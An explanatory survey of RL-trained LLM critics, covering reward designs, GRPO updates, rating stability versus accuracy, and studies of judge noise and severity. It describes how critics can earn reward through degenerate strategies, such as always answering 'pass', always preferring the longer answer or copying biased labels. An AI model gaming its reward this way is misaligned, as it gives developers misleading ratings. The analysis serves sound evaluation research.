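# Training AI critics for stable ratings and agreement with human labels

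## What is an RL-trained critic, and what is it rewarded for?

A critic is a language model that rates, compares or comments on the outputs of other models. Researchers also call it a judge, an evaluator or a generative reward model. It reads a request and one or more answers, usually writes out some reasoning, and then gives a verdict. Since 2025, many groups have trained critics by reinforcement learning (RL). The critic produces several verdicts on the same input, and a rule assigns each verdict a numerical reward. Training then makes verdicts with higher rewards more likely. Two critics with the same starting model and data can therefore behave quite differently if their reward rules differ.

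*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the critic's job with a request to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. Response 1 is a bare list with the correct order, 9.9, 9.11, 9.01, while Response 2 is a full sentence that wrongly puts 9.11 first. In pairwise rating, the critic sees both responses and names the better one. In pointwise rating, it sees one response at a time and gives each an absolute score, perhaps 9 out of 10 for the first and 3 for the second. Pointwise scores cannot depend on the order of the responses, but they can tie. To rank more than two responses, a program can combine many pairwise choices through a vote or a tournament, as *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes.

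Critics have three main uses. One is scoring benchmarks. AlpacaEval, for example, reports how often GPT-4 chose a model's answers over a baseline's. Another is selection, where a developer samples many answers to one request and keeps the one the critic rates highest. The third is supplying rewards to a policy, the model that learns from the critic's ratings of its outputs. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a large critic scores each answer of a small Llama model from 1 to 5, and the training code subtracts 1 and divides by 4, so a score of 4 becomes a reward of 0.75. The critic may itself be trained with RL. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) trained a critic this way, froze it, and then gave the policy a reward of 1 for any answer the critic rated at least as good as a reference answer, and 0 for a worse one. Any errors the critic learned in its own training carry over into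 the policy's training.

Learned raters are older than reasoning critics. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Ouyang and colleagues established it in 2022, people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model that assigns each answer one number. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their numbers. Such reward models give no reasons, and *CE-RM* (2026) lists weak calibration and poor generalization across prompts among their faults. From 2023 researchers prompted general models such as GPT-4 to act as judges. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that they then moved to supervised fine-tuning, to direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs), and finally to RL. The last step followed the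 example of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which had learned from problems with checkable answers. A critic's verdict can also be checked, against a preference label, and *JudgeLRM* (2025) and *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) were among the first to train critics with RL on this basis. By December 2025 NVIDIA had trained a 235-billion-parameter critic in this way to help train its own models, as *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, call RL on the correctness of the final verdict the dominant approach.

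### One training step

Most of these critics are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network alongside the policy to predict the expected reward. In actor-critic algorithms, that network is called the "critic", but it is unrelated to the critics described here. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares several outputs for the same input.

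Take the sorting task, and let the gold label, the reference rating that training treats as correct, be "Response 1 is better". The program samples four verdicts from the critic. Suppose they come out like this:

1. Response 1, because 9.9 is larger than 9.11.
2. Response 2, because it has better formatting.
3. Response 2, because 9.11 is larger than 9.9.
4. Response 1, with no check of the numbers, from a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first.

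A verdict earns a reward of 1 if it matches the gold label and 0 if it doesn't, so the four verdicts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the group average of 0.5 leaves +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, also 0.5, gives the advantages: +1, −1, −1 and +1. *FairJudge* (2026) writes the same rule for a critic as (reward − mean) / standard deviation. The update then raises the probability of verdicts 1 and 4, including every word of their reasoning, and lowers the probability of verdicts 2 and 3. If only verdict 1 had been right, the average would have been 0.25 and its advantage +1.73, against −0.58 for each of the others, so the update reinforces a correct verdict more strongly when correct verdicts are rare in the group. A clipping rule keeps any single update small, and most versions add a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

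Verdict 4 receives the same reward as verdict 1. Hong and colleagues criticize the method in general for giving one reward to the whole output, with no separate credit for choosing the right criterion. If the training data contains each pair in both orders, the habit behind verdict 4 should weaken over many inputs, because the first answer is the better one only half the time. This doesn't apply to a shortcut that correlates with the gold labels. If the annotators mostly chose the longer answer, always choosing the longer answer earns reward on most inputs.

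When every verdict in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the group contributes nothing to learning except through the drift penalty. This happens often with pairwise critics, since they have only two verdicts to choose from. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a technical report on the Evon language models, all of the critic's samples chose the same side in 78% of groups. The Evon developers responded with a graded reward that also depends on how close the critic's scores are to the reference scores. They also left out the division by the standard deviation, which would have turned tiny differences in reward into full-sized updates.

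### What the reward can be

Matching a gold label is one of several ways to earn a critic reward. The table shows the same four verdicts under four different rewards. In this example, the critic mostly favoured Response 2 in earlier rounds, verdict 4 flips when the two responses swap places while the other three stay the same, and a policy uses each comment to rewrite Response 2.

| Verdict | Match with gold label | Match with the critic's own verdicts | Correct in both orders | Better answer after revision |
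|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Response 1, 9.9 is larger | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Response 2, better formatting | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Response 2, 9.11 is larger | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Response 1, it comes first | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The first column shows an agreement reward, which measures how well the critic's judgments match gold labels. These labels often come from people, but a stronger model can supply them instead. For example, Gemini Flash labelled the Evon developers' preference pairs on a seven-point scale. The reward can also give credit for a partial match. *JudgeLRM*, for instance, combines terms for picking the right winner, for the scores themselves and for confidence.

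The second column needs no outside labels. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a vote for Response 1 as −1 and a vote for Response 2 as +1. It averages the critic's current votes, adds the average of the labels the critic reached for the same input in earlier rounds, and takes the sign of the sum as a pseudo-label. A verdict earns +1 for matching the pseudo-label and −1 for missing it, and all verdicts earn 0 if the sum is zero. (Matching verdicts whose written critiques most resemble the rest of the group earn a bonus of 0.1.) In the sorting example, the current votes split two against two, so the earlier labels, which favoured Response 2, determine the pseudo-label. The advantages become −1, +1, +1 and −1, the exact reverse of those under the gold label. Rewarding self-agreement helps on inputs where the critic is already right more often than wrong, but reinforces its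 mistakes on other inputs.

Stability rewards are given for reaching the same verdict across repeats or irrelevant changes. In *ConsistRM* the target changes along with the critic, but it can also be fixed. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), the critic judges a scenario against a set of rules at once. Its reward is the probability that this judgment is consistent with those a frozen copy of the starting model gives for each rule separately. A fixed target makes it harder for the critic to earn reward by drifting towards the same answer every time, and the trained critic still used the full range of judgments. However, any errors in the frozen copy's judgments stay in the target.

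Developers can also reward stability and agreement together. Whitehouse and colleagues give the critic a reward of 1 only if it is correct in both orders (the third column of the table), so a stable wrong verdict earns nothing. The Evon developers add up separate terms instead. Their critic outputs a score for each response as well as a ranking, and it earns 4 for the correct ranking and loses 0.5 if the ranking contradicts its own scores. Leaving aside the penalties for badly calibrated scores, a correct but self-contradictory output earns 3.5 and a coherent wrong one earns 0, so the gold label affects the reward much more than stability does.

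The rewards in the last column depend on how the critic's comments affect another model's answer. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) sample four critiques of one answer, let the policy revise the answer under each, and reward each critique based on the revision. But a policy may improve its answer whatever the critique contains. On WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks scored out of 100, a second attempt without a critique gained 0.97 points. The gain was 2.11 with a critic trained only on whether the revision beat the original, and 1.90 with one trained only on how good the critique looked by itself. The best result, 2.78, came from a reward based on whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the policy acted on it and whether that aspect of the answer improved. When Kim and colleagues shuffled these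 critiques among examples, the gain fell to 0.55, which is good evidence that their content mattered. However, another language model makes the judgments behind this reward, so it also depends on a rating.

In mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key, rewarding critics only for the policy's revisions has worked less well. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics on grade-school problems with rewards that depended only on the policy's answers before and after revision. The critics did not become good at judging whether the original answer was right. When rewarded for a correct final answer, they became conservative, preserving correct answers but fixing few wrong ones. When the reward was 1.0 for turning a wrong answer right and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, they became aggressive and led the policy to abandon correct answers. Xi and colleagues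 got better results by first training the critic's verdicts against the answer key, then adding the revision reward while keeping the verdict reward. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines the two rewards. Giving useful advice and giving correct verdicts are separable skills, and rewarding one does not reliably produce the other.

### Stability, agreement, accuracy and validity

Rewarding a critic for stable ratings or for agreement with gold labels does not guarantee accuracy, which is the match between a rating and the fact it is meant to report. Suppose a bathroom scale always reads 3 kg heavy. A person who weighs 70 kg sees 73 kg every time, so the readings are stable but wrong. If the owner adjusts a second scale to match the first, they agree with each other but are both 3 kg off. Similarly, a critic rewarded only for stability can give the same wrong rating every time, and one rewarded for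 agreement can learn to reproduce errors in the gold labels.

Validity is whether a reading measures what it is supposed to measure. A scale may report weight accurately, but that number would be a poor way for a doctor to measure physical fitness. Similarly, a critic could correctly count the factual errors in an answer, but its scores would not be valid if a benchmark published them as a measure of helpfulness.

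A constant error like the 3 kg is fairly harmless for some purposes. It doesn't change the order of any two people. It also has no effect in GRPO, which compares each reward with the group average, because adding 3 to every reward raises the average by 3 too. A scale that adds 3 kg only to people in red shirts would be just as stable, but it could put people in the wrong order. A critic that gives an extra point for neat formatting makes the same kind of error, and a policy trained on its scores is rewarded for neat formatting.

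Researchers in this literature commonly use "accuracy" to mean agreement with gold labels. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) separates accuracy on one random order of two responses, consistency when the order changes, and "pair accuracy", which requires the correct verdict in both orders. These distinctions are useful, but "correct" still means matching the benchmark's label, so even pair accuracy compares the second scale with the first. This hardly matters for the sorting task, where arithmetic determines which label is right. Hong and colleagues argue that in subjective tasks the verdict can depend on which criteria the judge applies and how it weighs them. In such cases, a gold label records how one group of annotators weighed the criteria.

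## What does rating stability measure, and does it track accuracy?

Developers test the stability of a critic's ratings by repeating an identical call, swapping the order of the responses, rewording the instructions, changing the rule for reaching a verdict, or switching to another version of the model. A critic can pass one of these tests and fail another. Most researchers who measured stability used general models prompted to act as critics, so their results describe how models behave before they are trained with RL as critics.

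### Five things that can change

The simplest way to measure a critic's stability is to give it the same comparison repeatedly. Verdicts can vary because a language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the critic's most common verdict on that pair. The rate varied widely between pairs. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict every time on 10 pairs, but departed from its most common verdict more than 20% of the time on 8 others. Yagubyan had chosen answers of similar quality, which makes verdicts more likely to change, and had shuffled their order between calls, so the 13.6% includes some effect of order.

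At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely word, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to small variations in how the provider's servers process requests. If the answers were still shuffled, their position could also explain some of it.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) found a much higher rate of changed outcomes, even at temperature 0, after rerunning the Arena-Hard benchmark in October 2026 with GPT-4.1 as the critic. The critic compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts in both orders, and a program combined the two verdicts into a win, a tie or a loss. Repeating the run with the same setup changed 21.2% of these outcomes. The overall score, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Between the first two runs,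 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. The two models were nearly equal overall, and most of the changes were on close calls. On a rerun, 43.4% of exact ties changed, compared with about 5% of the clearest preferences. This instability may be acceptable for ranking two models, but it is more worrying if each verdict becomes a training label.

Open-weight critics also give inconsistent verdicts across repeated runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three of them each judge the same MT-Bench conversations three times with sampling on. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of conversations.

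Swapping the order of the two responses tests position consistency. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed critics 1,120 pairs in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 25.3% of them, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. Each critic saw each order only once, so these figures also include ordinary variation between repeated calls. They still imply a minimum error rate, because at most one of two contradictory verdicts on the same pair can be right. At least half of the contradictory verdicts are therefore wrong, which means Llama 3 8B was wrong on at least 38% of its calls.

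Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested rewording by giving 25 critics 880 items under two instructions meant to ask for the same thing, such as whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". They also repeated each instruction unchanged to subtract the critic's ordinary noise. Rewording lowered agreement by 3.4 percentage points when critics judged the relevance of passages, 4.5 when they chose between responses, 5.7 when they checked facts, and 18.1 when they rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Much of the last drop comes from the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree, and merging the ratings into high and low reduced it to 7.4 points. No independent rater checked that the paired instructions ask for the same judgment, so slight differences in meaning could explain some of the drop in agreement.

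Two critics in this study show why repeat calls and rewording need separate tests. Llama 3 8B gave identical coherence ratings on every repeat, yet changed a third of them under the new wording. One DeepSeek critic's ratings matched on 63.0% of repeats and 62.8% of rewordings. This small difference doesn't show that the critic is immune to rewording, because its ratings already varied so much on repeat calls that rewording could add little further disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions from results where repeat agreement was below 90%.

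A change of decision rule is harder to interpret because the new rule may measure something different. When Yorke replaced Arena-Hard's usual criteria with criteria that put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes changed, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns would explain. The new criteria may have been meant to produce some of those changes. Feng and colleagues changed the format, comparing each critic's pairwise verdicts with the ranking implied by its pointwise scores. For GPT-5 Chat, the two matched on 78% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different strength, and on 42% when a single model had written them all. On the single-model answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of 13 critics when the order changed but eighth when the format did, while Llama 3.1 8B went from last to third.

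Finally, ratings can shift when the model is replaced by a newer version. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had five pairs of older and newer models score the same 977 Brazilian practice essays. The average score shifted in every pair, by between 19 and 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, and in no consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the essays 45 points higher on average than Sonnet 4, while Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between terms would see scores drop even if its pupils wrote equally well. Rescoring 20 fixed essays under both versions would usually detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would take about 100.

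### Contrast and noise

A given amount of repeat-call noise does more damage when the outputs are close in quality. Suppose a critic gives each output a verdict X of 1 (pass) or 0 (fail), and let q be the probability that a particular output passes on any one call. Some outputs have a high q and others a low one, with an average of m. For an output drawn at random and rated once, the average verdict is also m. Since X is only ever 0 or 1, X² equals X, and the variance of X is m − m². Adding and subtracting E[q²], the average of q² over all outputs, splits this variance into two parts:

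Var(X) = (E[q²] − m²) + (m − E[q²]) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

Let q be the probability that the critic passes a given output. Var(q) measures how much this pass rate differs between outputs, while E[q(1 − q)] measures noise, the average variance of repeated verdicts on the same output. Two calls on one output disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the average disagreement rate in a rerun test is twice the noise and does not measure Var(q).

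Suppose a critic passes one output with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.7. The average is 0.8, so the total variance is 0.8 − 0.8² = 0.16. Each probability is 0.1 from the average, so the contrast is 0.1² = 0.01. The noise is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.7 × 0.3, which is 0.15. Only a sixteenth of the variance therefore reflects a difference between the outputs. If the critic rates each output once, it rates the first higher 27% of the time, the second higher 7% of the time, and both the same 66% of the time.

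Averaging K independent calls per output divides the noise variance by K but doesn't change the contrast, so the total variance becomes 0.01 + 0.15/K. The contrast and the noise contribute equally at 15 calls, and the contrast accounts for 90% of the variance at 135 calls.

Repeating a call doesn't reduce an error that the critic makes every time, like the extra 3 kg on the bathroom scale. With pass/fail verdicts, repetition can make errors more frequent. Suppose the output with q = 0.7 deserves to fail. A single call gets it wrong 70% of the time, but a majority vote of 11 calls gets it wrong 92% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a critic that gets every item wrong in the same way under both wordings earns a perfect stability score in their test.

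In Yagubyan's data, a single call matched the critic's 50-call majority 86.6% of the time, and a vote of 11 calls matched it 95% of the time. For the 15 least stable questions, even 50 calls fell short of 95%. Yagubyan describes the mismatches as incorrect outcomes, but the study had no gold labels, so these figures measure how many calls it takes to recover the critic's usual answer, not whether that answer is correct.

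Making the critic deterministic also removes noise, but unlike averaging, it can remove the contrast between outputs too. If a critic always gave its more likely verdict, both outputs in the example would pass every time, leaving no noise and no contrast. In Yorke's results, when GPT-4.1 returned only a verdict, without reasoning first, a rerun changed 5.6% of outcomes instead of 21.2%. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the critic became more repeatable partly because it distinguished between outputs less often.

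Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the two methods against human labels, on the task of deciding whether a summary contradicts its source. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries. A majority vote of three calls raised balanced accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1 70B, from 69.8% to 72.3% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3-32B. Switching off sampling made the ratings perfectly repeatable but lowered balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is within the normal variation between runs.

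### Twelve critics and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit measures both noise and stable error on a large scale. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data. The critics, 12 general models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays on four tasks, but the provider withdrew access to the twelfth partway through. Every critic scored every essay at least three times at temperature 0.7. The critics had almost no room to reason before giving a score, so the results may not apply to critics given room to reason.

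Sunkavalli measured repeatability with a statistic called dependability, which is the variance between essays divided by the sum of that variance and the noise between repeated calls. With K calls per essay, the noise term is divided by K. For the Portuguese essays, the variance between essays was 13,716 and the average noise was 1,877, which gives a dependability of 0.88 for one call and 0.94 for two. Individually, nine critics reached 0.80 with one call and the other three with two. Setting the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the noise, depending on the critic.

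Dependability leaves out two larger sources of variance: differences between the critics' average scores (4,048) and their disagreements about particular essays (3,471). These differences recur on every call, so they don't lower a critic's dependability. If they count as errors too, the figure falls from 0.88 to about 0.59 for a critic picked at random, and unlimited repeats would raise it only to about 0.64.

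The differences in average score are differences in severity, a rater's constant tendency to score low or high. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points on the 1,000-point scale. Yet all 12 critics had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that released no details about the graders, so it is uncertain which critics are too harsh, but this doesn't affect the spread between critics.

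On each English task, two trained people had scored every essay. Their averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the critics' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. A range tends to widen with more raters, and there were 11 critics and only two people, but the critics' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the pair's. The critics' severity also varied with essay quality. On two tasks they were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, and on another they did the reverse.

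Sunkavalli then asked whether any critic could match a second trained human. For each task, the table shows the best critic's typical error (root-mean-square) and the typical difference between the two people, in points on that task's scale.

| English essay task | Best critic | Second trained human |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Set 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Set 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| Set 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

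The best critic won on only one of four tasks, even though picking the best of 11 after the fact favours the critics. The critics did better at ranking essays. The best critics' correlations with one human ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the other human.

Constant severity is easy to correct if some human scores are available. In an exploratory analysis added after the pre-registered one, Sunkavalli estimated each critic's average offset from a few human-scored Portuguese essays and subtracted it from the critic's other scores. Across critics, the typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-scored essays and to 160 with 100. A correction that also adjusted the spread of each critic's scores reduced it to 154.

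The remaining error is each critic's disagreement with the human scores on particular essays, and it varies between critics. The square of a critic's typical error is the square of its constant offset plus the square of this remaining error. Sonnet 4.6, the harshest critic in the study, had a typical error of 243 points and an offset of 189, so removing the offset would leave an error of about 153 (243² ≈ 189² + 153²). Llama 3.3 70B had a smaller typical error of 183, but its offset was only 30, so removing it would still leave an error of 181. Sonnet 4.6 would therefore be the more accurate of the two after correction.

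These errors matter most at a pass mark. If the human scores are correct, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Calibration on 100 essays cut this to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so more than a quarter of the pass/fail decisions were still wrong.

### Can consistency stand in for accuracy?

Stability still matters, because an unstable critic can't be very accurate, whatever it has learned about quality. Noise is unrelated to anything a rating might be meant to predict, so it can only weaken the rating's correlation with that criterion. The correlation cannot exceed the square root of the stable share of the rating's variance. In the pass/fail example, this limit is √(0.01/0.16) = 0.25 for a single call and 0.71 for the average of 15 calls.

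Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, require a critic's ratings to be stable before comparing them with human ratings. They add typos, line breaks and synonyms to the critic's instructions, then fit a statistical model to all the resulting ratings to estimate one underlying quality for each output. They measure reliability as the variance of these estimates divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty about each estimate. To pass, a critic must score above 0.7 and use the rating scale in much the same way under every version of the prompt. When rating the factual consistency of summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.91 and Gemini 2.5 scored 0.55. When deciding whether a line of dialogue was understandable, all seven critics scored between 0.34 and 0.53, which could mean that the critics were noisy or that the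 lines hardly differed. The "quality" in this model is whatever a critic's ratings have in common across prompts, so it would include a fixed preference for long answers.

Feng and colleagues use consistency to assess critics without any human labels. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, and the critic compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. The first score is the share of pairs on which the critic gives inconsistent verdicts in the two orders. The second covers contradictions across pairs, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. The answers come from six models of very different strength in the easy version and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of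 the hard ones, and it was the best of the 13 critics on both versions. A full run costs less than $7.

Feng and colleagues tested whether these scores track accuracy by comparing them with the same 13 critics' error rates on labelled benchmarks. On LLMBar, where one answer is correct and the other is written to look better than it is, the rank correlations were 0.80 for order contradictions and 0.79 for inconsistent rankings. On RewardBench 2 they were 0.89 and 0.88. A correlation of 1 would mean that consistency ranked the critics exactly as accuracy did. This is good evidence that SAGE can help a developer choose between off-the-shelf models. But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 is wide, running from roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

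Differences in capability are also an obvious explanation for the correlation. The critics range from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation therefore doesn't show that making a given model more consistent would make it more accurate. Feng and colleagues reduced order contradictions by 16.1% by having the critic write one rubric per question and reuse it for every pair, but a fixed rubric could have that effect whether its criteria were good or bad.

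They also argue that inconsistency sets a lower bound on error, because a set of correct verdicts would form a consistent ranking. This is correct, but the bound can be zero for a very inaccurate critic. A critic that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict when the order changes, and its verdicts form a perfect ranking by length. A critic that calls every pair a tie also gets a perfect score on both measures. Ordinary models rarely behave this way, which is why the correlation between consistency and accuracy is high across them. Training a critic to be consistent encourages such behavior, as the next section discusses.

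A few of the critics in SAGE had already been trained, including the *JudgeLRM* critics, which were trained with RL to match gold labels. On the hard version, the 7-billion-parameter critic contradicted itself on 64% of pairs, compared with 82% for its base model, but the 3-billion-parameter critic did so on 76%, compared with 69% for its base model. Feng and colleagues suspect that the smaller model overfitted to biases in its training data. With only two models this is a guess, but the smaller model's result shows that rewarding agreement with labels doesn't guarantee stability.

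Feng and colleagues also gave 50 of the questions to 20 graduate students, whose verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. They conclude that human labels may not be a reliable gold standard. However, they deliberately gave the two orders of each pair to different people. The human figures measure how often people disagree with each other, while the critics' figures measure how often a model disagrees with itself, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.0% on the hard pairs doesn't show that it is steadier than a person. Combining different people's verdicts can also produce inconsistent rankings, even when each person is consistent. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, taking one verdict from each can produce a cycle.

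### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

SAGE covers only verdicts, while *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) also examines the reasons critics gave for them. Four models wrote performance reviews and career statements from 80 invented employee profiles, then acted as critics at temperature 0. They answered yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it had at most 200 words or a constructive tone, and justified each answer. Every critic judged each text 90 times.

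The verdicts were almost perfectly stable, with average agreement between 99.3% and 99.99% across the sets of questions, but the justifications often varied. Shergadwala grouped justifications that cited the same evidence and measured the share of runs in the largest group. On questions about word limits, that share was only 19% for the reviews and 30% for the career statements. A critic might count 185 words on one run and 192 on another, and answer "yes" both times. When the critic had to find something specific in the text, such as two project examples, the share was usually above 90%. On questions of tone and style, it ranged from 35% to 83%.

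For tone and style, a low share isn't necessarily a fault, because a text can have several action-oriented phrases and a critic that cites a different one each time may be right every time. But a text has only one correct word count, so if the largest group contains 19% of runs on average, at most about 19% of runs can have given the right number.

Shergadwala did not check the verdicts against the facts, so the study doesn't show how many were wrong. An inaccurate word count still gives the right verdict if the text is well under the limit. But the same method would fail on a text close to the limit, such as one of 205 words, and 90 identical verdicts on a shorter text would not reveal this. Counting words takes one line of code, and Shergadwala recommends using a program to check every criterion that a program can verify.

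## What happens when a critic is rewarded for stability?

Rewarding a critic only for giving the same rating each time makes it more decisive in whichever direction it already leans. Any gain in accuracy depends on how often that leaning was correct.

### The arithmetic of self-agreement

Suppose a critic says "pass" about a particular output with probability p, and earns a reward of 1 whenever two independent calls on that output agree. Since two calls disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), the expected reward is

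1 − 2p(1 − p)

If a critic says "pass" with probability p, its expected reward for stability is p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, and rises to 1 at p = 0 and p = 1. Its slope, 4p − 2, is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below 0.5. Training therefore pushes p towards 1 if the critic already says "pass" more often than not, and towards 0 if it usually says "fail", whether or not the output deserves to pass.

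In this example, a critic rates ten items. It gives the right verdict with probability 0.7 on six of them and 0.4 on the other four. The table shows what happens if training makes the critic always give the verdict it already favours on each item.

| Items | Right before | Right after | Two calls agree before | Two calls agree after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six easier items | 0.70 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
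| Four harder items | 0.40 | 0 | 0.52 | 1 |
| All ten | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.556 | 1 |

Stability nearly doubles, while accuracy rises by two percentage points. That gain depends on the mix of easier and harder items. With five of each, accuracy would fall from 0.55 to 0.50, but a developer who tracked only stability would miss the drop because the stability score would still be perfect.

A majority vote over many calls to the untrained critic would also reach 0.60. Training gets the same result from a single call, which uses less compute, but it removes a useful sign of uncertainty. Before training, the critic's votes split on the harder items, whereas afterwards its wrong verdicts are as consistent across calls as its right ones.

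The calculation treats each item separately, but a single network produces all the verdicts, so an update for one item also affects others. The network can easily earn the full reward on every item by always giving the verdict "pass", regardless of the output.

Economists and computer scientists faced the same problem when designing payments for human raters. Under a scheme called output agreement, two raters see the same item and earn money if their answers match. A rater who thinks an essay deserves an unusual grade is then more likely to be paid for reporting the grade most people would give, and two raters who always answer "pass" are paid every time. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed an alternative called peer prediction, which uses one rater's report to predict another's and pays the first rater according to how good the prediction was. Honesty is then a rater's best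 strategy if the others are honest, but raters can also settle on answers that carry no information.

In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh removed the reward for constant answers by taking how often two raters' answers match on the same item and subtracting how often they match on *different* items. The same correction would stop a critic from being rewarded for passing everything. It wouldn't stop a critic from always preferring the longer response, because those verdicts vary between items but repeat perfectly on the same item.

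### Models trained on their own majority answers

Most experiments with this kind of reward involve models that solve problems, not critics. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) trained models on unlabelled test questions. It sampled 64 answers to each question, treated the most common one as the label, and gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024 without being given any correct answers.

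In the ten-item calculation, accuracy can't rise above that of the initial majority vote, but the trained models did better. On another set of competition problems, a smaller model's average answer ended up more than 20 points more accurate than its initial majority vote. Learning from questions where the majority was right presumably helped the models correctly answer other questions too, including some where the majority had been wrong.

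Some of the improvement may have come from the smaller model learning to finish its answers rather than getting better at mathematics. Before training, it solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were correct. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists spurious rewards and contaminated data as other possible sources of such gains, and describes when label-free training works as an unsettled question.

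Zuo and colleagues' explanation of how a model can learn from bad labels is important for critics. Early in training on AIME, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were scattered over many numbers, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers. When the label was wrong, most of the other answers were wrong too, and they correctly earned 0 because they didn't match it.

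The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds because the few mistaken rewards have the most influence. If a wrong answer makes up 16.6% of a group and receives the only positive rewards, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.24 and every other answer an advantage of −0.45. The update reinforces the wrong answer, even though more than four-fifths of the rewards in the group may be correct.

A pairwise critic without a tie option has only two possible verdicts, so all its wrong verdicts on a given pair are the same. If the majority label is wrong, training rewards every wrong verdict and no right ones, so reward accuracy is no higher than label accuracy. The results on GPQA, a science benchmark with four options per question, are consistent with this. Across the six main models, training changed GPQA scores by between -1.4 and +4.9 points, compared with gains of 5.4 to 27.3 on AIME. GPQA also requires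 more factual knowledge, which practice on unlabelled questions can't supply, so the number of options may not be the only reason for the smaller gains.

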